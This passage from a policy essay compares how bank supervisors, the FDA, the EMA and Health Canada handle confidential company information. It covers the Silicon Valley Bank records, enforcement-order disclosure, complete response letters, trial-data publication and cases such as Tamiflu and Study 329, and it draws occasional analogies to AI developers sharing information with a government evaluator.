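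Technical methods may also let supervisors publish something useful sooner. Flood, Katz and colleagues argue in *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* that the choice between confidentiality and transparency pushes policy toward extremes. They propose limited sharing through statistical methods that protect privacy and through secure computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. An agency might use such methods to publish figures on a group of banks without revealing any one bank's data. That would help people who study the banking system, but not an investor who wants to know about a particular bank.

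Gannon and colleagues, two lawyers in private practice and a former Treasury official, normally disagree about bank policy, but they agree that supervisors regularly use CSI to protect their own staff. They accept confidentiality for trade secrets and national security. Their argument also applies to supervisors who are too harsh. Outsiders can't tell whether examiners have grown too close to the banks or are pursuing political goals of their own, because almost nobody sees the analysis behind their decisions.

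### The Silicon Valley Bank records

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had once held more than $200 billion in assets, and its failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of the inspector general's review. On April 28 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with more than two dozen confidential documents, including examination results and letters to the bank. One letter, from November 2019, covered the bank's governance and risk management.

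Examiners had noticed many problems at the bank before it failed. At the time of its failure, it had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to CCUL's account of the review. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*).

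This supports the critics, because supervisors could let warnings accumulate for years without anyone outside asking why. But publicity might not have saved the bank. If the Federal Reserve had published the warnings a year earlier, the bank's managers might have fixed the problems, or its depositors might have run sooner, since most deposits were above the insured limit. The letters also support the defenders of secrecy a little, since they show examiners putting serious criticism in writing.

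The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work and chose what to release. It acknowledged that a longer study could reach different conclusions. The inspector general's report that September provided a check on the review, and the Federal Reserve's head of supervision wrote that the report's findings "reinforce the results" of the first review.

No rule required the Federal Reserve to release its supervisory records on Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed explains in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the events were exceptional and that "the substantial public interest outweighs the need" for confidentiality. By that standard, the public learns about supervision mainly when it has gone badly wrong. If examiners spot a problem at another bank and make its managers fix it in time, the record stays secret, so supervisors can't point to their successes.

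### When enforcement orders became public

Before 1989, supervisors generally kept their enforcement orders against banks secret. After many savings and loan associations failed, Congress required supervisors to publish the orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) uses this change to study how supervisors behave when the public can see their orders.

They first had to find orders that nobody had published. They identified many from public documents that terminated them, and collected others from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives. They then compared these with the orders that supervisors issued between 1989 and 1997. Chicago Booth's summary of the 2020 version of the study gives the main figures:

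- **Bad loans.** A bank with more troubled assets than three quarters of banks was 1.48 times more likely to get an order than a bank with fewer than three quarters of them. After the change it was 1.75 times more likely.
- **Newspapers.** In places with more newspapers per resident, supervisors became 40 percent more likely to issue orders and acted 31 percent faster.
- **Wording.** Orders grew 46 percent longer and took another 5.5 years of education to understand. They also contained more boilerplate.
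- **Failures.** Banks under an order were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than such banks had been before the change, and they failed nearly nine months sooner.

So publicity seems to have made supervisors quicker to act, as critics of secrecy would hope. Supervisors also relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see, which may be partly a drawback, because examiners are most useful when they find what outsiders can't. The failures fit the argument about runs. Depositors withdrew their money when they learned of an order, even though banks under orders improved their capital ratios slightly compared with banks that had none.

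The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because the savings and loan crisis was going on at the same time and the 1989 law changed much else about bank regulation. *Observing Enforcement* considers the crisis and competition among the possible confounding factors. The newspaper result helps, because a national change in the law would not by itself make supervisors act faster where there were more newspapers.

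The result on failures is harder to interpret. Supervisors were directing more of their orders at banks with visibly bad loans, and some of those banks would have failed anyway. The set of earlier orders is also incomplete, and if it left out many banks that failed while under an order, the years of secrecy would look safer than they were. An earlier failure is also not always worse, because a bank that can't recover often costs the insurance fund less if it closes before it loses more money.

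The pattern from the 1990s may not hold today either. Campbell (2026) reports in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* that public enforcement actions by bank regulators have fallen steadily over the past decade under both parties. Publishing orders evidently doesn't guarantee that supervisors will keep issuing them.

### Do banks tell examiners more because reports are secret?

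Examination reports were confidential both before and after 1989, so Kleymenova and Tomy's comparison can't show what would happen if supervisors published them. It also doesn't measure what bankers told examiners. The increase in boilerplate comes closest to supporting the argument for candor, since officials apparently wrote less plainly once outsiders could read their orders. But enforcement orders are formal legal documents, and officials may have added stock phrases to satisfy lawyers. An examiner's letter to a bank's directors might not change in the same way.

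Examiners wrote the Silicon Valley Bank letters under secrecy, and nobody knows what they would have written without it. The letters also don't show what the bank's executives kept to themselves. Examiners now know that the Federal Reserve may publish their letters if a bank fails, and some may have become more guarded since 2023. Outsiders can't check this, because the later letters are confidential.

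The banks' reaction to the OCC breach shows that they care who gets their information. But they feared that hackers would use it against them, which is different from fearing that the public would read an old report. Banks are also an imperfect guide to how AI developers would react, because developers deal with CAISI by choice.

A better test would compare examination reports from before and after a change in what supervisors publish. For example, if bankers became warier once an examination could lead to a public order, reports from the early 1990s might record fewer voluntary admissions than those from the mid-1980s. Those reports are all more than 25 years old, so the OCC's 2026 proposal could let researchers make the comparison, unless the agency has destroyed them or finds good cause to withhold them.

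## When does the US drug regulator release what companies submit?

Bank supervisors seldom publish examination reports, even old ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps almost everything in a drug company's application secret while it decides whether to approve the drug, but releases a good deal afterwards. Companies planned around this timetable for decades. In 2025 the FDA began publishing letters that reject drugs, without first changing a regulation that appears to forbid this.

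### One drug's file

Suppose a company is developing a pill for heart failure. By the time it applies for approval, its file at the FDA holds the recipe for the pill, the design and results of each trial, records on individual patients, and years of correspondence. Which parts of this file the FDA may release depends mainly on how far the drug has progressed toward approval.

**During trials.** Before testing the pill on people, the company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. Under section 312.130 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can't disclose that the application exists unless that is already public. There are small exceptions; for example, a patient who took the pill can ask for a copy of any safety report about their own case. Federal law requires companies to register most later-stage trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, so outsiders can usually find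 out that a trial is under way, but they can't see what the company told the FDA.

**While the FDA is deciding** whether to approve a drug, section 314.430 applies the same rule to the later application to sell it, as Dickos, Butler and Wicks (2025) explain in *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*. A parallel rule covers biological products such as cell therapies. If the company has told investors about its application, the FDA can acknowledge it too, but still can't release the data in it. The one exception is that the commissioner can publish a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs to consider "a specific pending issue".

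The FDA relies on this exception when it asks a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) published a background package for a committee discussing deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency published the package before making its decision, and such packages often contain individual reviewers' conclusions.

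If the FDA won't approve the pill as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the application's problems and recommending ways to fix them. Because the company can then do more work and apply again, the regulation does not treat the letter as the end of the application, and the file stays confidential. The company itself may get to see more than the public does. Dickos and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a federal judge held that the FDA had not justified withholding its internal reviews from Vanda, a company that had received such a letter.

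If the company gives up on the drug, the FDA must release the drug's safety and effectiveness data to anyone who asks, unless the company shows "extraordinary circumstances".

Once the FDA approves a drug, it can release a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, reports of adverse reactions with the names removed, and its correspondence with the company, including any earlier rejection letters. It can also release trial protocols that contain nothing confidential. If the drug has a new active ingredient, a statute requires the FDA to post the main documents behind its decision within 30 days of approval.

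The FDA releases the full safety and effectiveness data on request once it could approve a generic copy, which may be many years after it approves the original drug. European and Canadian regulators publish trial reports much earlier. The FDA generally keeps manufacturing methods and the exact quantities of ingredients secret for as long as they have commercial value.

### What counts as a trade secret?

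Section 20.61 divides companies' secrets into trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It defines the latter as valuable business information "of a type customarily held in strict confidence". The FDA may not release either, but the law protects them differently.

The line comes from *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). The group, part of a consumer organization, had requested studies of the safety and effectiveness of lenses that surgeons implant in the eye after removing a cataract. The FDA refused to release them, relying on a broad definition of "trade secret" from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under that definition, almost any information that gives a business an advantage over its rivals can qualify.

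The federal appeals court in Washington thought that definition far too broad for a public records law, because it would have left little for FOIA's separate category of confidential commercial information to cover. The court limited trade secrets to a secret and commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its product and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to production. A lens recipe therefore qualifies, but trial results do not, because nobody uses them to manufacture lenses. The court sent the case back to decide whether the results were confidential commercial information instead. The FDA later copied the court's definition into section 20.61.

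This definition would probably cover an AI developer's training method but not its figures on how much AI speeds up its research, although most businesspeople would call those figures trade secrets.

Section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code gives trade secrets extra protection. It makes revealing information that the FDA has acquired under the drug laws about "any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection" a crime. The section applies to "any person", so it covers former officials, whom the Trade Secrets Act may not cover. It does not cover trial results, for which companies depend on the weaker Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's own regulations.

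The same group later requested records on drugs that companies had stopped testing for health or safety reasons. It argued that publication would keep other companies from repeating dangerous experiments on people. In 1999 the appeals court refused to weigh that benefit against the harm to the company. In its view, Congress had already weighed the two when it wrote Exemption 4, so even a strong public interest in the information doesn't override the exemption.

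### Secrecy and data exclusivity

Drug companies also have a protection that doesn't depend on secrecy, called data exclusivity. Normally, a rival can sell a generic copy of the heart pill without repeating the trials. It shows that its pill has the same active ingredient and behaves the same way in the body, and the FDA relies on its earlier finding that the original was safe and effective. But for five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, a rival generally can't submit an application that relies on the first company's trials. If the rival challenges a patent, the wait is four years. For biological products, the FDA can't approve a copy until 12 years after it approved the original.

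Exclusivity means that companies lose much less money when their data is published. Even if every page of the pill's trial reports appeared online on the day of approval, a rival could not use them to sell a copy in the US until the exclusivity period ended. To sell one sooner, it would have to run its own trials, which is usually the expensive part.

Still, a rival can learn from the reports which dose failed or which patients benefited most, and use that to design a better trial of its own drug. Companies also worry that regulators in countries with weaker exclusivity might accept the published data from another applicant. And the exclusivity period begins at approval, so it doesn't protect a company whose drug the FDA has rejected.

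AI developers have no equivalent of the exclusivity that drug companies get. Exclusivity works because a company can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval, which the FDA can withhold from a company that copies another's drug. AI developers can generally release a model without anyone's approval, so there is no approval to withhold from a developer that learns something useful from a rival's test results.

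### What does it cost the government to break a promise?

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide case, the Supreme Court explained when the government must compensate a company for breaking a promise of secrecy. Companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency studies of a pesticide's effects on health and the environment before they can sell it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could disclose much of this data and use it when considering other companies' applications.

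Monsanto argued that this took its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. It used the law of Missouri, which followed the broad Restatement definition, so test data could count as a trade secret here even though the appeals court had excluded such data from FOIA's definition a year earlier. Whether the government had taken the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each study:

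| Date of submission | What the pesticide law promised | Did later disclosure or use take property? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use for rivals without permission | Yes, if it broke the promise |
| After September 1978 | Disclosure and use on terms set out in the law | No |

The government would therefore have to pay compensation for breaking an explicit promise about information it already has, but it can offer worse terms for later submissions. The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout, but the Court did not treat it as a promise, because it forbids only unauthorized disclosures. A developer that wants this protection from CAISI would need a clear commitment in a statute, or perhaps in its agreement with CAISI, before it sends anything.

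The remedy is also limited, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards but could not use the Fifth Amendment to stop the disclosure. A company seeking compensation has to prove what its secret was worth, which is hard if it never meant to sell it.

### The FDA publishes its rejections

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters. Two later commissioners, Scott Gottlieb and Robert Califf, explored the idea but backed off for administrative and legal reasons, according to BioPharma Dive. Gottlieb wrote in 2019 that the obstacle was a lack of staff to black out confidential passages, not industry's objections.

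The case for publication rests largely on how companies describe their own rejections. FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. In almost a fifth of cases, the company issued no press release. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader article by Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Seven letters cited higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company told the public, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The letters are old, but the comparison is good evidence that investors and patients can't rely on companies to describe a rejection fully.

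On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters in the name of "radical transparency". This changed little, because the FDA had since approved all the drugs discussed in the letters, and the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that nearly all of the letters were already on the FDA's website in the approval documents.

The main change came that September, when the FDA posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly after sending them. It did not ask for public comment first. It removed what it considered trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but left in the companies' names. It also blacked out the names of the officials who had signed the letters, citing Exemption 4, which protects companies' information. Dickos and colleagues could not think of a plausible basis for using the exemption this way.

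One of the letters had rejected Capricor's cell therapy. According to CGTLive (2025), the company complained that the FDA had not warned it and had left out its reply, so Capricor posted the reply itself. FDA regulations, like the general rule on pre-disclosure notice, require the agency to notify a company before releasing information that may be confidential, but they are written for cases in which someone has requested the records. The FDA was posting these letters on its own initiative, so it could claim that it had no duty to notify the company.

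### Is publication legal?

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It asked the agency to stop publishing complete response letters (CRLs), redact confidential information fully, and let companies comment on redactions before anything went online. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that, of 127 published letters about unapproved drugs, at least 61 revealed a rejection that was not yet public, and at least 36 concerned applications that nobody had publicly disclosed or acknowledged.

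Those 36 letters are the FDA's biggest legal problem, because section 314.430 forbids it to reveal that such an application exists, and a letter rejecting the application does that. Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer now in private practice, argues that publishing letters on unapproved drugs violates both the agency's regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to RAPS's *Expert*. An agency may change a long-standing policy, but courts expect it to explain why, and it has to follow its regulations until it amends them.

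The FDA's main answer is that it wrote the letters. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, conceded that companies own their private commercial information but wrote that "the deliberations of agency scientists are not the property of the drug's sponsor". The regulation partly supports this, because it defines an application by what the company submits. But it also lists correspondence between the FDA and the company among the records that become available after approval, which implies that the letters aren't available before then. The letters also discuss the company's trial results, which still come from the company when the FDA repeats them.

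The exception for summaries probably doesn't apply. Ropes & Gray doubted that the text of a letter is a "summary" of data, or that a general wish for openness is a specific pending issue. The FDA has also cited Executive Order 14303, which directs agencies to release scientific information that will substantially affect important decisions, but an executive order can't repeal a regulation.

The FDA has a stronger legal case for disclosure when a company has abandoned its application, because the regulation already makes the safety and effectiveness data in those applications available to anyone who asks. The hardest cases are letters about drugs that a company is still pursuing and has discussed publicly. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't prevent the FDA from releasing these letters if it has removed everything confidential, so the dispute is over what counts as confidential.

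The FDA routinely blacks out manufacturing problems but leaves in most of its criticism of trials and statistics. Dickos and colleagues argue that this criticism can be just as sensitive, because a rival could learn a trial's main measure of success or use the FDA's objections to avoid the same mistakes. Their argument is weaker for the measure of success, since companies usually have to list it on ClinicalTrials.gov when they register the trial. But the FDA's objections may be the part of the letter that competitors find most useful. Makary gave this as a reason to publish, hoping that companies would waste less money if they could see what the FDA had told others. The company that paid for the failed trial loses out when its competitors can learn from it.

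Dickos and colleagues also worry that FDA officials will write less useful letters if they expect the public to read them, much as bank supervisors put more boilerplate into their orders once these were public. A company might then have to ask the FDA what its letter meant. But Ritu Baral, an analyst at TD Cowen, said investors' reaction had been "unanimously positive", according to BioSpace's *FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*.

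### Stopping and starting

The FDA stopped posting letters after it received the petition but did not announce this. Outsiders have since had to work out the policy from what appeared on the website:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The FDA pauses publication |
| July 8 | The health department, which oversees the FDA, confirms the pause |
| July 10 | The FDA posts a new batch of letters |
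| Mid-July | The department confirms that the pause is over |
| November 12 | Fierce Pharma reports that publication seems to have paused again |
| By December 2 | The FDA has posted two letters that it sent in November |

Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters in the July batch, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. Most concerned product quality and factories, and only three raised clinical issues. PharmaVoice found some so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. The department told Fierce Biotech that the FDA had used the pause to strengthen its procedures for reviewing and redacting letters. The petition asked for fuller redaction, among other things, but an unreadable letter doesn't help patients or other drug companies.

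The November pause in publishing rejection letters, which Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, was short if it happened at all. The FDA rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on November 13, and a week later it rejected Capricor's cell therapy for the second time. Both letters were online by December 2, according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*. Hobbs advises companies to assume, when they write their press releases, that investors will soon see the letter.

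With Capricor, the FDA went further than posting a letter and issued its own statement, which accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" in its main study. In *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, Wu (2026) reports that the alleged violations included breaking the rules meant to hide who was receiving the treatment and changing the statistical plan after the fact. If the accusations are right, patients have a strong interest in knowing about them. But the FDA chose when to speak and how much to reveal about a product it had not approved.

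Section 314.430 had been in force for four decades, and it did not prevent any of this. A reverse-FOIA suit is little use to a company that doesn't know a release is coming. Drug companies also have reason not to sue an agency that will judge their next product, and the petitioner's decision to stay anonymous suggests that they worry about this. A company might be able to claim compensation under *Monsanto* by arguing that it applied while the regulation promised secrecy, but it would have to show that the letter revealed its property and not just the FDA's opinion.

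Makary started publishing the letters informally, and he left in May. A later commissioner who dislikes publication could end it just as informally, so people who want the letters public have as much reason as the companies to want a settled rule.

The administration's 2026 agenda includes a rule that would give the commissioner broader authority to release the letters and end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The rule would remove the barrier in section 314.430 but perhaps not the one in the Trade Secrets Act. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosure under that act only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. Adopting the rule after public comment would satisfy the procedural condition. It is less certain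 that Congress has given the agency the power to issue it, which may be why Makary also asked Congress for explicit authority before he left.

The FDA had 180 days to answer the petition, a deadline that Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) calculated as October 17. Writing on October 28, Morrison still considered the policy's legal status unsettled. He expects the letters to come up again when Congress renews the fees that drug companies pay for FDA reviews, which is due by the end of September 2027.

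## What happened when Europe and Canada published trial data?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, publishes trial reports soon after it decides on a drug, often years before the FDA would release them. EMA began publishing them in October 2016 under Policy 0070, and Canada followed in 2019. Both regulators let companies hide commercial secrets if they identify and justify what they want to hide. EMA has agreed to black out very little, and there is little sign that publication hurt the companies. But publication takes a lot of staff time, and EMA stopped publishing most reports for almost five years.

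### How a company asks for a redaction

EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains that Policy 0070 covers the clinical part of an application. That part includes the company's overview and summary of its evidence, the report on each trial, and appendices such as the trial's protocol and statistical methods. EMA does not publish the manufacturing sections or the full records of individual patients. The policy applies even if the company withdraws its application or EMA recommends against the drug.

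Suppose the company with the heart pill applies in Europe, and one of its trial reports mentions a plan to test the pill on kidney disease. The company wants to black out that sentence. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2023) sets a timetable of up to 84 days:

1. **Proposal.** The company sends EMA a readable copy of every document with the sentence marked. In a separate table it gives the page, the exact words, and a detailed explanation of how their release would harm it. It also confirms that it has searched public sources and not found the information there.
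2. **Validation.** By day 10 EMA checks that the package is complete.
3. **Assessment.** By day 47 EMA accepts or rejects each redaction, in whole or in part, and enters its reasons in the table.
4. **Response.** The company has a week to agree or disagree.
5. **Publication.** The company sends a final version by day 74, and EMA publishes it by day 84 with a watermark on every page that forbids commercial use.

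EMA can reject a redaction because the information is already public, contains nothing innovative, or should be public in the general interest, or because it finds the company's justification insufficient or irrelevant. To justify redacting the kidney plan, the company could argue that a rival might start its own kidney trial first, and EMA has accepted redactions of other companies' development plans. EMA would almost certainly refuse to hide how many patients fainted after taking the pill.

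A company that still disagrees can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. EMA then publishes the report with the disputed passages blacked out until the court decides on the suspension. If a company does not supply its documents at all, EMA publishes a notice of non-compliance.

This test is harder for companies to meet than FOIA's Exemption 4, which has not required them to show harm since *Argus Leader*. However, EMA does not publish the completed tables, so readers can see that text was redacted but not why.

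### How much did EMA black out?

EMA has published figures for two periods. The first set is in its *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). The second set covers COVID-19 medicines and comes from *Policy 0070 relaunch*, a presentation by EMA specialist Quigley (2023). A "procedure" is usually one application, either for a new drug or for a new use of an existing one.

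| | First year, 2016–2017 | COVID-19 medicines, 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Procedures published | 54 | 46 |
| Procedures with proposed commercial redactions | 28 | 7 |
| Procedures with any accepted | 19 | 3 |
| Pages published | 1,308,244 | 206,771 |
| Pages with commercial redactions | 134 | 21 |
| Share of pages | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first year, companies proposed 454 redactions, and EMA rejected 76 percent of them. It found the justification insufficient in 216 cases and the information already public in 172, sometimes for the same redaction. Many companies had evidently not checked what they or EMA had already published. The redactions EMA accepted most often concerned a product's exact composition, the details of laboratory tests, and future development plans.

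The figure of 0.01 percent understates how much the redactions mattered. A company may care about only a few lines in a report of more than a thousand pages, and the policy doesn't cover the manufacturing sections, which hold many of its most valuable secrets. The rejection rate is a better guide to how companies fared, although it partly depends on how much they asked to redact.

Companies removed far more to protect patients' privacy. In half of the first-year procedures, they blacked out every case narrative (an account of what happened to an individual patient, such as one who had a serious side effect). Researchers need these narratives to check whether a company classified a side effect correctly. EMA now tells companies to anonymize narratives rather than delete them by default. It also requires companies to consider how useful a report will be after anonymization, but Ferran and Nevitt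 (2019), in *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, pointed out that EMA's guidance does not clearly define usefulness.

In 2017 EMA published a document whose redactions readers could see through, because the company had not locked them. A member of the public reported this the next day, and EMA took the document down within hours. EMA judged the risk to patients negligible, but the same mistake in an AI developer's capability report could reveal a working attack.

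### The 2020 court rulings

People can also request documents from EMA under the EU's general law on public access. Two such requests led to the Court of Justice's first rulings on drug application files. One was for a trial report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A pharmaceutical company made that request, according to Brennan (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Denies EMA Appeal to Release Documents*. The other request was for toxicology reports on Bravecto, an animal flea treatment from MSD Animal Health and its affiliate Intervet.

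In November 2015 EMA decided to release the reports with some redactions. The companies sued, arguing that EMA should presume such reports confidential in their entirety. In 2017 the Court of Justice left a suspension of the release in place, but the General Court ruled for EMA in 2018. On appeal, the advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, sided with the companies on the presumption, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020).

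In January 2020 the Court went against that advice and dismissed both appeals, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains. It held that an agency can either presume that a category of documents is confidential or examine each document. A company that objects to release must identify the passages and explain how releasing them would "concretely and reasonably foreseeably" harm it. It must do this before the agency decides, because a court will judge the decision on what the agency knew at the time. PTC had not told EMA which passages worried it, so evidence it produced later did not help.

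The companies also argued that a complete report, even one made up partly of published facts, gives a competitor a "roadmap" for developing a similar product faster. Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* reports that the Court rejected this too. The argument is more plausible than its rejection suggests, since a well-organized account of what worked can save a rival time even if no single page is secret. But it would apply to nearly every trial report, so accepting it would in effect have restored the general presumption of confidentiality.

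cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* criticizes the Court for acknowledging that people might misuse the data but not doing enough about it. The rulings do leave companies with a heavy burden. They don't establish that release was harmless, only that these two companies had failed to show otherwise. And because the presumption remains optional, a future EMA that preferred secrecy could try to use it.

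### Canada's rules

Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, used to routinely keep detailed trial data secret. One researcher wanted data on five drugs but would not sign its confidentiality agreement. A court ordered the regulator to release the data anyway, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada ordered to release clinical trial information to researcher*.

In March 2019 the government changed the legal status of the data. Under the regulation in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), information about a clinical trial stops being confidential business information once Health Canada approves the drug or finally refuses it. There are two exceptions:

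- data that the company did not use to support the drug's proposed use, which might reveal plans for other uses
- descriptions of tests or methods that only this company uses, though not the results it got with them

The minister can release everything else without telling the company. In practice, Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) invites companies to propose redactions and justify them, much as EMA does. But a European company can argue that releasing almost any passage would harm it, whereas a Canadian company must also show that the passage fits one of the exceptions or isn't clinical information.

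Drug companies wanted data on refused drugs kept secret. The government replied that Health Canada had reviewed those applications too, and that releasing the data would let the public see how. Companies also objected to the release of data they had submitted before the regulation existed. The government answered that without this older data, Canadians would get no data on the vast majority of drugs they may be taking. Some academics and health professionals thought even the two exceptions were unnecessary, because companies already had data exclusivity. The government left its draft unchanged. The US government might owe compensation under *Monsanto* if it released previously submitted data this way.

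Users must promise not to use the data commercially, including to support an application to sell a drug anywhere in the world. To save work, Health Canada accepts documents that companies have already redacted for EMA, and the two agencies can review a package together.

Health Canada aims to publish within 120 days of starting on a package but often takes much longer. In the first five months, it released only one drug package and one device package (Brennan, 2019, *Health Canada’s Public Release of Drug, Device Clinical Data Picks Up Steam*). Health Canada's *Clinical information releases in progress* still lists a request about breast implants from May 2023 and a cancer drug, Imjudo, from August 2023, alongside entries from December 2025. The list includes no reasons for the delays.

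### Tamiflu

The best-known uses of trial reports began before or outside these programs. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, partly because a pooled analysis of ten trials had concluded that it reduced complications and hospital admissions. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, wanted to check that conclusion against the full trial reports. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, the reviewers recount that Roche raised concerns about patient confidentiality and asked to see their analysis plan first.

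In January 2011 the reviewers asked EMA instead, under an earlier policy of releasing documents on request. Within four months they had 16 unredacted reports totaling 25,453 pages, according to *Open data 5 years on*. But Roche had not given EMA the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because EMA had never asked for them.

The Cochrane team eventually obtained reports from the manufacturers as well. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and made nausea and vomiting more common. It found no reduction in hospital admissions.

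The full trial reports changed the argument about Tamiflu but did not end it. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, researchers generally agreed by 2016 that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day, but Cochrane and investigators sponsored by Roche still disagreed about how it does so. No set of trials could settle whether it prevents deaths. Observational studies suggested that it does in severely ill patients, so the article still recommended keeping stockpiles for them. The full reports gave a better answer to the question the trials were designed to address, but governments were mostly buying the drug for emergencies that the trials had not covered.

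### Study 329

The second case concerns the antidepressant Paxil. A 2001 journal article on a trial known as Study 329 reported that the drug was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18. New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, in 2004 for allegedly suppressing and misreporting trial data. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

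Independent researchers then reanalyzed the trial and reached the opposite conclusion, as Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) reports. They had the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34 percent of the 275 participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the forms mattered because, in the researchers' view, some events that the original analysis had given milder labels, such as "mood lability", belonged under suicidality.

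The journal attached an expression of concern to the 2001 article only in 2025, after a critic sued over it. A judge dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

Both cases support giving outsiders more than a company's own summary, but they are weaker evidence for Policy 0070. EMA gave the Tamiflu reviewers unredacted reports, which it would not publish today. The Study 329 researchers relied on completed case report forms, which neither EMA nor Health Canada publishes. If a company put a suicide attempt under the wrong heading, a reader of a published report might find the error in a case narrative, unless the company had blacked out the narrative.

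### Almost five years without most reports

Much of the work of publication is unrelated to secrets. In the first year, 14 of the 54 packages failed EMA's initial check, most often because companies had misnamed files. Companies also often hid patients' details badly, or not at all, in supposedly final versions. EMA had too few staff to meet its target of publishing within 60 days of the decision.

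Then Brexit forced EMA to move from London to Amsterdam. The agency cut back publication in 2018 and suspended it that December, later making an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed publication in September 2023, starting with drugs that contain a new active substance. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, proposed adding the other new applications and major new uses of existing drugs from the second quarter of 2025, but leaving out generics and other copies. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (May 2025) describes how companies can temporarily hide interim results from trials in which patients and doctors still don't know who is getting the drug.

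Under the 2024 proposal, EMA would wait for a request before publishing reports on the drugs it skipped. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, had earlier suggested that EMA similarly review commercial redactions only on request. Publishing on request saves much work on documents that nobody reads. But a doctor who wants the evidence on a drug from 2020 may have to request it and wait, while the reports on many drugs from 2017 are already online.

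EMA could easily suspend publication because Policy 0070 is its own policy. Canada's regulation is harder to reverse, but it only permits the minister to disclose the data, so it can't guarantee that Health Canada will have enough staff to do so.

### Do companies leave things out?

Companies can also respond by leaving confidential details out of their trial reports. Stephen Bamford of the drug company Janssen advised others that this is the safest way to keep such details from being published, according to Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*.

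This might explain part of the fall in proposed redactions, from 52 percent of procedures in the first year to 15 percent of the COVID-19 procedures. Companies may also have learned which requests EMA rejects, or have been reluctant to look secretive about vaccines during a pandemic. The figures can't separate these explanations.

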